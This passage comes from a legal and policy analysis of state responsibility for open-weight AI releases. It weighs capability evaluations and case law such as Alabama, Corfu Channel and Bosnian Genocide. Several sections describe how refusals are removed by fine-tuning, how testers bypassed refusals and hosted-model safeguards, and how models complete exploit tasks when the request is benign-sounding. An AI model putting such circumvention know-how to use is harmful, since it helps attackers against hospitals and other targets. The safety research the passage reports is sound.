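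AISI also uses simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

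Other measurements of the cyber gap are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model is about level with a closed model from four months earlier in cyber skills and with one from six months earlier in overall ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of research summaries, gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tests for its successor, GLM-5.3, in October 2026. The figures are too close together, and the methods too different, to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

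Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, criticises CAISI and Epoch for testing models in simple, standardised set-ups. On coding tasks, for example, the models do not get the software tools they learned to use in training. The newsletter also points out that CAISI's choice of benchmarks greatly affects its result. These criticisms are fair, but even on the newsletter's reading of Epoch's index, the gap has stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model.

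If State A's company published a model as capable as the best closed models, and open models would otherwise lag by four to eight months, the release would add 60 to 120 expected deaths at the illustration's invented rate of 15 a month. Most releases are smaller advances. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open model at the time. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better on cyber tests, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by July 27. If it did, GLM-5.2's lead would have lasted about six weeks, which would mean roughly 20 expected deaths at the same rate.

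These measurements may understate how much a release helps a criminal. CAISI tested the closed models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. If the hosted services refuse or ban someone, an open model several months behind may be the best tool available to them.

### What the best open models can do in an attack

The lag alone does not show that an open model is dangerous, since a model could trail closely behind harmless ones. State C also needs evidence of what the models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the two institutes, offers some. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the multi-step attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

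The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A hospital in State C might have such a network. But the simulated attack was easier than a real one would usually be, because nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms did not count against the model, and the designers had built in a path to the final goal. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, the most serious result. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

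A failed attempt also costs the attacker little. AISI calculates that one long run at "The Last Ones" would cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A criminal who can try an attack on hundreds of networks may find a one-in-ten success rate good enough, even though it is a poor result in a test.

### The evidence on biological attacks

A pathogen could kill far more people than a computer intrusion, but it is less clear that a model would help anyone make a pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models. Over eight weeks they worked without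 human guidance on five tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

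State A could cite this trial, but it gives only limited reassurance. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. The participants were also novices, whereas the group in State B might include a trained biologist. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

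The trial used mid-2025 versions of closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. By early 2026, open models had caught up with most of them on Epoch's general index. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2, slightly above the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial. If biological skill follows general ability, the trial gives a rough idea of how much an open model could help a novice at the start of 2026. It provides little information about the stronger models released since.

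The trial also suggests that the illustration is sensitive to its first assumption. If a release raised the monthly chance of an attack by a factor of 1.4, from 0.05% to 0.07%, it would add 12 expected deaths over six months instead of 90. Succeeding at a laboratory task differs from succeeding in an attack, so the figure of 12 is no better founded than 90. The trial compared AI with the internet, whereas marginal risk compares a new model with everything already available, including older models.

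OpenAI made that second comparison before it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers acted as an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They trained the model to stop refusing requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and computer attacks. They compared the result with o3 and three open models from Chinese companies.

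The modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on every biology benchmark in OpenAI's own set except one, where it scored one point higher. On most of these benchmarks, some existing open model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. The non-profit SecureBio helped run four further tests, on which the modified model was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of a DeepSeek model with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group found that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

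OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release, but its comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain the rival models in the same way. Epoch's index also supports the company's conclusion on general ability, since gpt-oss scores 140.8 and an Alibaba model released eleven days earlier scores 145.8.

The study does not show that later releases are safe. When OpenAI published it, the company was already treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If open models follow closed ones in biology with the same lag as elsewhere, an open model should have reached a similar level by the first half of 2026. A company that released such a model could not rely on OpenAI's results, though it could use the same method.

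### Whether safeguards survive

Wallace and colleagues found that further training brought gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while leaving its other abilities largely intact. They point out that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so the group in State B might not have to do the training itself. AISI also says that learned refusals are often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's own testing, and AISI got past the refusal with little effort.

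People can misuse some models with little alteration. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests about computer attacks in CAISI's tests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the request did not mention a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI regards these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested the model with the built-in safeguards in place.

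A government should therefore judge a release by what the model can do once its refusals are removed. If State A's officials approved the release because the model refused 99% of harmful requests, they would be relying on a safeguard that an attacker can remove. A properly informed observer would know this, since researchers already knew of the weakness when OpenAI ran its study in 2025.

Filtering the training data is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, whereas refusal training only teaches the model not to share it. If filtering works, an attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which should be harder than removing a refusal.

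OpenAI had disappointing results with a mild form of filtering, which roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets that went into gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference on biology tests between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction. Stricter filtering might still work, because half of a large dataset may teach a model most of what the full dataset would. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading, that an attacker may gain little by putting biology data back in. However, a model that can search the web can look up some of what it never learned, and OpenAI's earlier work had found that web access substantially improves scores on biological risk tests.

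### What the record of misuse can prove

State C's case would be stronger if it could point to earlier attacks in which criminals used open models. Wallace and colleagues cite reports of people using language models to write phishing messages and exploits, but do not separate open models from hosted ones. The allegations about Chinese military work with Meta's models show that people ignore licence terms, but do not establish that anyone was harmed.

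The public record probably understates the misuse of open models. The developer of a hosted model can see what its users ask for and can report abuse, but nobody can monitor a model on a private machine in this way. Investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. State A therefore cannot infer much from a low number of known incidents.

Researchers' demonstrations are better evidence of what is possible. According to Epoch AI's summary of a study from late October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. No criminal was involved, and because the result came after the model's release, it does not directly prove what an observer knew beforehand. But the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July had already made such a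 result predictable.

### What the calculation leaves out

Open models also help defenders, which the illustration leaves out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

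Both could be right about different defenders. A technology company can start using a new model within days, while the hospital in State C may run old software that nobody has time to update. The benefits and harms may therefore fall on different people in different countries. If open models prevented 200 deaths from attacks in State A and enabled attacks that killed 90 people in State C, the world would be better off overall, but State C would still have a complaint.

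AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, during which defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A release that shortens the lag leaves defenders less time, and the harm then depends on how much of this work is unfinished.

The calculation also ignores the effect of each release on the next one. Suppose that ten companies in turn each publish a slightly better model, and that each release raises the monthly chance of the attack by 0.015 percentage points. Each company can truthfully say that it added only 1.5 expected deaths a month, but together they have added 15. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a government that looks only at marginal risk might approve all ten without deciding to accept the total.

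One release may also lead to the next one sooner. Rival developers can learn from published weights or build on them, and a company that has lost its lead may feel pressure to publish its own model. Earlier releases may therefore be part of the reason an equivalent model would appear "in six months anyway". If those releases all came from State A, its government would be relying on a baseline it had helped to create.

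The danger from a model also changes after its release. People find better ways to use it, and cheaper computers let more people run it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer take a year or less to match the best performance available at a given time. Copies of a released model also remain in circulation after better models appear.

Nobody has measured the two probabilities, and this is the most serious gap. The tests show what a model can do, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and how well their targets are defended. A court could ask whether a careful observer would have recognised that the release increased this kind of danger, and roughly how serious the danger was, but it could not require State A to have calculated a figure such as 0.2%.

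### What State A could have known

Governments can learn a good deal about a model before its weights are public. Moonshot's Kimi K3 became available as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, eleven days before its weights were due to be released. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, though they updated it in August. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that Moonshot later released the weights. Officials in Moonshot's home country could have read the assessment or run similar tests.

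A former US official who was leading AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time recalls in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, although the results then stalled inside the government. A week of testing would not have delayed a release for long, so State A could not easily claim that testing was impractical. Whether the law requires a state to test a model is a separate question about due diligence.

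What developers publish may not be enough for a state to foresee the danger. Z.ai announced that its model GLM-5.2 was good at coding, but reported no results of its own on computer attacks or on the strength of the model's safeguards. An official who read only the announcement would have had to guess at both. Because the Commission expects a state to keep identifying dangerous activities on its territory, State A's failure to ask for this information would count against it.

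Even without testing the particular model, State A could expect open models to approach the abilities of today's closed ones within months. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models lag by four to eight months, they would reach similar abilities between August and December. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, so State A could not be sure that any one model would have these abilities. The expected timing would still give a careful government a reason to examine the next release.

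The strength of State C's case therefore depends on which attack took place. If the group in State B used a model released after July 2026 to shut down a poorly defended hospital network, State C could point to published government tests that described almost exactly that ability. If the group used the model to make a pathogen, State A could reply that the only large laboratory trial had found at most a modest effect. State C would then have to show that the model was much stronger than those in the trial, or that its makers had results suggesting a larger effect.

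## Does misuse by a foreign actor relieve the releasing state?

The attack by the group in State B is normally not State A's own act, but the group's misuse of the model does not excuse State A for failing to take care before the release. International tribunals have held states responsible for their own carelessness even when someone else did the harm. The misuse matters more when State C asks for compensation, because State C would have to show that proper care by State A would have prevented the attack. This could be hard to show, since the attackers might have used another model.

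Arguments about misuse often conflate attribution, breach and causation. Attribution concerns whether the law treats the attackers' conduct as State A's own. Breach concerns whether State A failed in its own duty of care. Causation concerns whether that failure was linked closely enough to State C's injuries that State A must pay for them. State A can therefore be in breach even if the attackers' conduct is not attributed to it, and it may still owe no money if causation is not established. All of this assumes that some duty of care covers the release, which is open to doubt.

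### Whose act was the attack?

The leading case on attribution is the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), which lawyers usually call *Bosnian Genocide*. It concerns the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces took the town and killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued the neighbouring Yugoslav state, now Serbia, which had financed those forces and paid some of their officers.

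A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of groups that depend on it completely, and of people who act on its instructions or under its effective control. The International Court of Justice required proof of instructions or control for each operation in which the violations occurred. General influence over a group was not enough, and Serbia's support did not meet this standard.

State A has a much weaker connection to the attack than Serbia had to the killings at Srebrenica. It has never heard of the group, and it did not instruct anyone by letting a company publish a file to the whole world. If State A's intelligence service had directed the attack, the attack would be easy to attribute to State A, but then it would hardly matter that the model was open.

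A private company's decision to publish is not State A's act either. But under the general rule that Walton cites, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. State A's regulator is an organ of the state, so its failure to act is attributable to State A. State C can base its whole claim on that failure without attributing the attack to anyone.

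### Why knowing assistance rarely fits

State C might try to treat State A as an accomplice. The rule on complicity is Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a separate text from the Prevention Articles. Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it knowingly aids another *state* in a wrongful act that would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The group in State B is not a state, so Article 16 does not cover aid to the group.

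Even if State B's government had carried out the attack, State C would have difficulty proving that the releasing state had the required knowledge and intent. Article 16 requires the assisting state to know the circumstances of the wrongful act, and the Commission's commentary adds that it must have intended to facilitate that act. A government that lets a company publish a model for everyone usually has no particular attack in mind.

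*Bosnian Genocide* shows how demanding this is. Although the Genocide Convention has its own rule on complicity, the Court gave "aid or assistance" much the same meaning there as in the general law. Serbia had supported the perpetrators for years. But Bosnia could not conclusively show that the authorities in Belgrade were told of the commanders' decision to kill the men when it was made, so the Court found no complicity.

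The Court also distinguished complicity, which requires a positive act, from a failure to prevent, which a state can commit by doing nothing. Permitting a private release looks more like a failure to prevent. If a government laboratory in State A had published the weights itself, that would be a positive act, but State C would still have to prove knowledge.

### The *Alabama* arbitration

The closest precedent for breach is the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, because it concerned dangerous products that private firms built in one country and others armed and used elsewhere. During the American Civil War, agents of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, ordered ships from British yards while Britain was neutral. One of them, later named the *Alabama*, left Liverpool without its guns and took them on in the Azores from two supply ships that had also come from Britain. It then attacked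 American merchant shipping. The introduction to *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)* puts its captures at seventy vessels.

Britain had plenty of warning about such ships. *The Alabama Arbitration*, an older history of the dispute, reports that Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, told the foreign secretary on 18 February 1862 that another ship, the *Oreto*, was meant for the Confederates. The cover story was that the Italian government had ordered the ship, but the Italian consul in Liverpool knew nothing about the order. American diplomats also complained about the *Alabama* while it was being built.

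The arbitrators' award, reproduced on Trans-Lex, an online collection of legal texts, held that Britain had failed to use due diligence because, despite the warnings, it took no effective measures in time. Its orders to detain the *Alabama* came too late to be carried out, its pursuit of the ship achieved nothing, and its colonies later let the ship into their ports. Britain had to pay $15.5 million in gold. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign the award but accepted that the authorities had not shown due diligence over the *Alabama*.

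Britain's failure was one of omission. The tribunal did not treat the Confederates' attacks as British acts, and it did not need to.

The tribunal's ruling on the *Oreto*, later renamed the *Florida*, helps State C even more. A court in Nassau had acquitted the ship, which then spent four months in the Confederate port of Mobile. The tribunal held that neither fact relieved Britain of the responsibility it had already incurred. The months in Mobile resemble the time that the group in State B spends removing a model's safeguards on its own computers. In both cases, the state that let the product go can no longer reach it, and other people are free to prepare it for an attack.

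State C should be more careful with the award's remark that "the ultimate step, by which the offense is completed", cannot absolve the offender. The tribunal was discussing the commission that made the *Alabama* an official Confederate warship, and denying that it could cure the earlier violation of neutrality. The "offender" was whoever had violated Britain's neutrality. Because the remark was not about causation, it is not a ruling that the final attack never excuses an earlier failure, although it looks like one out of context.

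A more basic limit of the precedent is that its standard came from a treaty. Article VI of the *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain, 1871 (Washington Treaty)*, published by Trans-Lex, required the arbitrators to apply three rules. The first required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop people fitting out a ship in its jurisdiction if it had reasonable ground to believe that the ship would make war on a friendly power. In the same article, Britain declared that it did not accept these rules as the law in force when the claims arose. It let the arbitrators assume that it had undertaken to follow them, in order to strengthen friendly relations and provide for the future, and the two countries agreed to observe the rules between themselves from then on. A statement of the British position in The Gazette likewise describes the rules as a voluntary undertaking that did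 not oblige a neutral to prevent such acts in all circumstances.

The award is therefore weak evidence that customary law imposed such a duty in 1862. State C would have to rely on later authorities to establish the duty. It could then use *Alabama* to show how a tribunal applies a duty of diligence when someone outside the state's control does the damage.

The products also differ. A warship that belligerents order during a war has one obvious purpose, and the first rule depended on what the government had reason to believe about a particular ship. A general-purpose model has many users, nearly all of them harmless, and State A will seldom have reason to believe anything about a particular user.

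### Albania and the unknown minelayers

In *Corfu Channel*, the Court based Albania's obligations on general principles of law rather than on a treaty of this kind. These principles included a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states.

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, along a route that the British navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked in 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the *Volage* struck another while towing the *Saumarez*. The explosions killed 45 people and wounded 42, according to the International Court of Justice's own summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 mines from their moorings in the same channel.

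Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the International Court of Justice (1949) found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge. The Court also refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters.

The Court did, however, let Britain rely on indirect evidence, because a state's exclusive control of its territory often keeps the victim from obtaining direct proof. Albania had watched the strait closely for months. The minelayers would have had to spend at least two hours within about 500 metres of the coast. The Court sent experts to test the view from a lookout post on a moonless night, and they saw and heard a small, blacked-out boat go by. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

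Albania therefore had a duty to warn shipping. Its lookouts reported the British squadron at about one o'clock, nearly two hours before the first explosion, and the authorities did nothing. The Court voted eleven to five to hold Albania responsible for the damage and the deaths. It later awarded Britain £843,947 of the £875,000 claimed, and made no reduction for the fact that someone else had laid the mines. The International Law Commission cites the case in its commentary on state responsibility to show that a second cause does not ordinarily reduce what a responsible state must pay.

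*Corfu Channel* is less helpful to State C than it first appears. The minelayers had already acted when Albania kept silent, and nobody had to make another choice before the mines exploded, so the Court could hold Albania liable without considering whether a later crime breaks the chain of causation. Here, the group in State B decides to attack only after State A has allowed the release.

The Court's reasoning about proof is more directly useful. State C cannot inspect State A's correspondence with the company or its unpublished test results. But suppose State A had quietly told its own hospitals to install urgent security updates a week before the release and had warned nobody abroad. A court could infer that officials knew of the danger, much as the Court inferred knowledge from Albania's close watch on the strait.

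### From breach to compensation

In *Bosnian Genocide* the Court held that the massacre was not attributable to Serbia and that Serbia was not an accomplice. But it found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia did nothing although it had influence over the perpetrators and should have been aware of the serious risk. Despite this breach, the Court held that Serbia owed no compensation for the deaths.

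Under paragraph 430 of the judgment, a state breaches the duty if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have contributed to preventing the crime. How much it must do depends largely on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. That capacity varies with the state's distance from events and its links with those involved. A state cannot defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed. The Court considered such proof irrelevant to a duty of conduct, especially since several states acting together might succeed where one could not.

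Read literally, the test of influence favours State A, which has no influence over strangers in another country. State C would reply that State A had a good deal of influence over whether those strangers obtained the model, because it could lawfully regulate the company that published it. This argument extends the test from influence over people to influence over their tools. That is reasonable for a duty that rests on a state's power over hazardous activities at home, but the Court has not taken this step. In *Bosnian Genocide* it expressly limited its ruling on prevention to the duty in the Genocide Convention.

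The test for reparation, in paragraph 462, is stricter. The Court would award compensation only if there was a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the injury. To find that link, it had to conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia done its duty. It could not, so Bosnia received a declaration that Serbia had breached the Convention instead of compensation. Doubt about whether Serbia could have stopped the killing was no defence to the breach itself.

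The Court returned to causation in *Armed Activities* (2022), when it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million for damage it had done in a war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Court still required a direct and certain link between the breach and the injury, but added that the link can vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury. In Ituri, a district Uganda had occupied, the Court reversed the burden of proof. Uganda had to pay even for harm by other armed groups, unless it showed that its failures as the occupying power had not caused a particular injury.

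State A does not occupy State B, so State C would itself have to prove the causal link. It could still use the Court's reasoning about Ituri, where Uganda breached a duty that included protecting people from violence by others. If a duty exists to guard against misuse, a court has some reason not to treat misuse as breaking the chain of causation. This argument is harder to make against State A, which could only stop or delay a publication, whereas Uganda had soldiers and administrators in Ituri.

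In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court kept the same test for reparation and confirmed that a state can be responsible for a breach without proof that the breach caused damage. State C might therefore win only a declaration, with no money for the patients' treatment. Its government may still find that worthwhile, since a declaration would establish what State A must do before the next release.

Even if the causal link existed, compensation would also be limited. The *Alabama* tribunal refused, by three votes to two, to make Britain pay for the pursuit of the Confederate cruisers, because it could not separate those costs from the general expenses of the war. It unanimously refused to compensate lost future earnings, which it thought too uncertain. By analogy, State C could recover the cost of repairing its hospitals more easily than the cost of a new national cyber-defence programme. The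 Commission's articles also take the victim's negligence into account, so compensation might be lower for a hospital that had ignored an available security update for a year.

### The case for relieving State A

State A can make a serious argument that it should not be held responsible for what the group did. The attackers chose to attack, removed the safeguards from a general-purpose model and picked their victims, while other people used the same model for ordinary work. Common-law courts often treat a free and deliberate act as a new cause that displaces earlier ones. The International Law Commission's example of the weapons stockpile rests on a similar intuition. State A also did not encourage the attack and gained nothing from it.

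The attack also took place under the authority of State B, whose police can search the group's premises and arrest its members. State A cannot send officers there without State B's consent. If every state polices its own territory, some government always has both the duty and the power to stop an attack. Making State A pay might encourage State B to do less policing.

Computers, encryption software and chemistry textbooks raise the same problem, because criminals predictably use all of them. If a foreseeable crime abroad were enough to make the country of origin responsible, states that export useful things would be responsible for much of the world's crime.

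In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* (2026), the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. Developers control training and release, the builders of products control what a model can access, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. He compares open models to Drupal. If someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, he argues, the site's owner is at fault because the owner decides what the site does. This is a policy argument, not a statement of international law, but a court might find it attractive.

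But the same principle supports part of State C's case. If responsibility follows control, State A and its company are responsible for the decision to release, because they controlled it. The essay accepts that the release of a very dangerous model might be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. It also mentions that in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The customer's fault does not excuse the bar, because the bar could see that harm was likely.

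The argument from free choice is convincing on attribution and fairly strong on compensation, but weak on breach. If State A had a duty to take care against misuse, misuse cannot be a complete defence to breaching that duty, because the duty would then never apply in the situations it exists for. State A would do better to argue that it never had such a duty.

Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, takes a similar view of states that use AI in their own cyber operations. He separates factual causation (whether the harm would have occurred without the state's conduct) from legal causation (whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). He argues that an outsider who exploits a well-documented weakness in an AI system does not break the causal chain, though a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals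 is a well-documented technique, so State C could use this reasoning. But it is only an analogy, because the governments Marques discusses chose to deploy the tools themselves.

State B's duty also does not replace State A's. When separate wrongful acts by two states contribute to the same damage, each state is responsible for its own act, according to the International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility. A court could rule on State C's claim against State A without first deciding whether State B was also at fault. The ICJ did this in *Corfu Channel* when it ruled against Albania without determining who laid the mines and without Yugoslavia as a party.

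State B may also have done nothing wrong. Its duty to stop the group depends on what it knew or should have known, and its police may have had no warning, since nobody can monitor a model on a private machine. In that case, no government could have stopped the attack once the group had the weights, so the argument that State B should have prevented it fails.

The worry about textbooks and computers is a stronger objection to the strict liability Walton proposes than to a duty of diligence. Diligence requires little or nothing for most products, and it would not require much more for most model releases.

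### "Someone else would have released it"

State A may argue that a rival in another country would soon have published an equally capable model. The founder of Drupal says a ban should be imposed only if it would do more than move access to another country. As a legal defence, the argument affects breach and compensation differently.

Under paragraph 430 of *Bosnian Genocide*, a state cannot excuse its inaction by showing that its efforts would not have sufficed, which counts against State A on the question of breach. The Court's remark about combined efforts is also relevant. If State A and a rival state both allowed such releases, and each could excuse itself by pointing to the other, neither would be in breach, although together they could have kept the model from the public. An equivalent model that is already public may reduce the marginal risk, but State A's prediction about a rival's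 plans is a much weaker reason for doing nothing.

The plea may succeed on compensation, depending on when the attack took place. Suppose that the rival would have published its model six months after State A's company did. If the group attacked three months after the company's release, it would have had to wait for the rival's model, and in the meantime the police might have found the group or the hospital might have repaired its network. If the group attacked after nine months, the rival's model would already have been available for three months, and State C would struggle to show that stopping State A's release would have made any difference.

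If both models were public and the group chose State A's, a strict "but for" test would let both states escape responsibility, since each could argue that the other's model would have been enough. National courts sometimes relax the test to avoid this result. In *Armed Activities* the ICJ recognised that damage can have several concurrent causes, but it has not ruled on two releases that were each sufficient to enable the harm.

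In the earlier illustration, the release raised the monthly chance of an attack from 0.05% to 0.2%. If an attack then occurs, and nobody knows which tools the attackers used, there is a 75% chance that it would not have happened that month without the release. If the release raises the chance only to 0.07%, that figure falls to about 29%. The ICJ has not set a percentage for "sufficient certainty", but State C could hardly succeed with 29%, and even 75% might not satisfy a court that refused compensation for Srebrenica. Evidence that the attackers used State A's model would help considerably, though State C would still have to show that an older model would not have been enough.

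### Three versions of the case

Suppose first that nobody foresaw the misuse. Competent testers found no dangerous ability in the model before its release, and State A had no other reason for concern. A year later, the group finds a new technique that makes the model far better at attacking hospital networks. State A has probably not breached any duty of care. The *Alabama* tribunal decided something similar about the *Shenandoah*, which left London as the merchant ship *Sea King* and became a Confederate cruiser near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously found no British failure up to that point. By three votes to two, they held Britain responsible only for what the ship did after it secretly recruited men in Melbourne, where the local authorities had been negligent. State A would be in a similar position if it later helped the group, for example by failing to stop its own citizens from joining.

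State C has a stronger claim if tests before the release had shown the ability that the group used. Suppose government testers had reported that the model could take over a weakly defended network in one attempt out of ten, and State A did nothing. This kind of misuse was then foreseeable, although nobody could have named the attackers or the hospital. If a duty of care covers the release, State C has a good argument that State A breached it. *Alabama* supports this only in part, because Britain had been warned about particular ships. Compensation is doubtful because State C would have to prove which model the group used, that the group could not have succeeded with another, and that reasonable precautions would have stopped the attack. A declaration of breach without compensation, as in *Bosnian Genocide*, seems the most likely result.

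State C is in the strongest position if it gave State A a specific warning. Suppose that, ten days before the planned release, State C's government tells State A that a named group intends to use the model against hospitals running particular software, and State A lets the release go ahead without replying. This is close to how Britain treated the American complaints about the *Alabama*, and a court would find it hard to call State A's conduct reasonable. State C would also have better evidence of causation. If the hospitals needed only three weeks to replace the vulnerable software, and State A could have delayed the release for a month, State C could show fairly precisely how a delay would have prevented the attack. State A could still avoid paying compensation by proving that the group already had another model capable of the same attack, but it would still be responsible for ignoring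 the warning.

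## What follows from the fact that a release cannot be recalled?

Once a company has published a model's weights, neither the company nor its government can get them back. The law of state responsibility normally requires a state in breach to stop its wrongful conduct and restore the earlier situation, but after a release neither step helps State C much. State A therefore has to take most of its precautions before publication. If it does not, there is a good argument that it breaches its duty on the day of the release, even if the attack comes months later. Some duties continue afterwards, mainly to share information and give warnings. The rules on compensating victims when nobody was at fault are still only recommendations.

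### Why withdrawal fails

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 is a typical case. If the Chinese government had decided a month later that the release was a mistake, it could have ordered Z.ai to delete the files from its download page and shut down its hosted version. That would have inconvenienced people who did not yet have a copy, but it would not have removed the copies others had already downloaded.

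If GLM-5.2 were withdrawn, people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies. Users may also have uploaded the files to other sites, and Chinese officials cannot close a site in another country without that country's help. Cloud companies that serve the model to customers hold their own copies. Nobody can list the private copies. Someone who fine-tunes GLM-5.2 and posts the result under a new name has published different files, so a search for the original may miss them even though the new model keeps most of the original's abilities.

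Published weights need no licence key, so their developer cannot disable them by withdrawing one, as the makers of some software can. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still work at certain chokepoints.

### The recall of June 2026

The US order of June 12, 2026 had a much greater effect because it concerned hosted models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.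 National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Whether access to a hosted model counts as an export is a separate question.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned first to a set of American organisations.

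Anthropic considers the order an overreaction. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but even if Anthropic is right, users lost only 19 days of access and the government was able to correct its mistake, whereas a government that wrongly allows an open release cannot undo it. State A therefore has a reason to delay a release when the evidence is unclear, because it can end the delay at any time.

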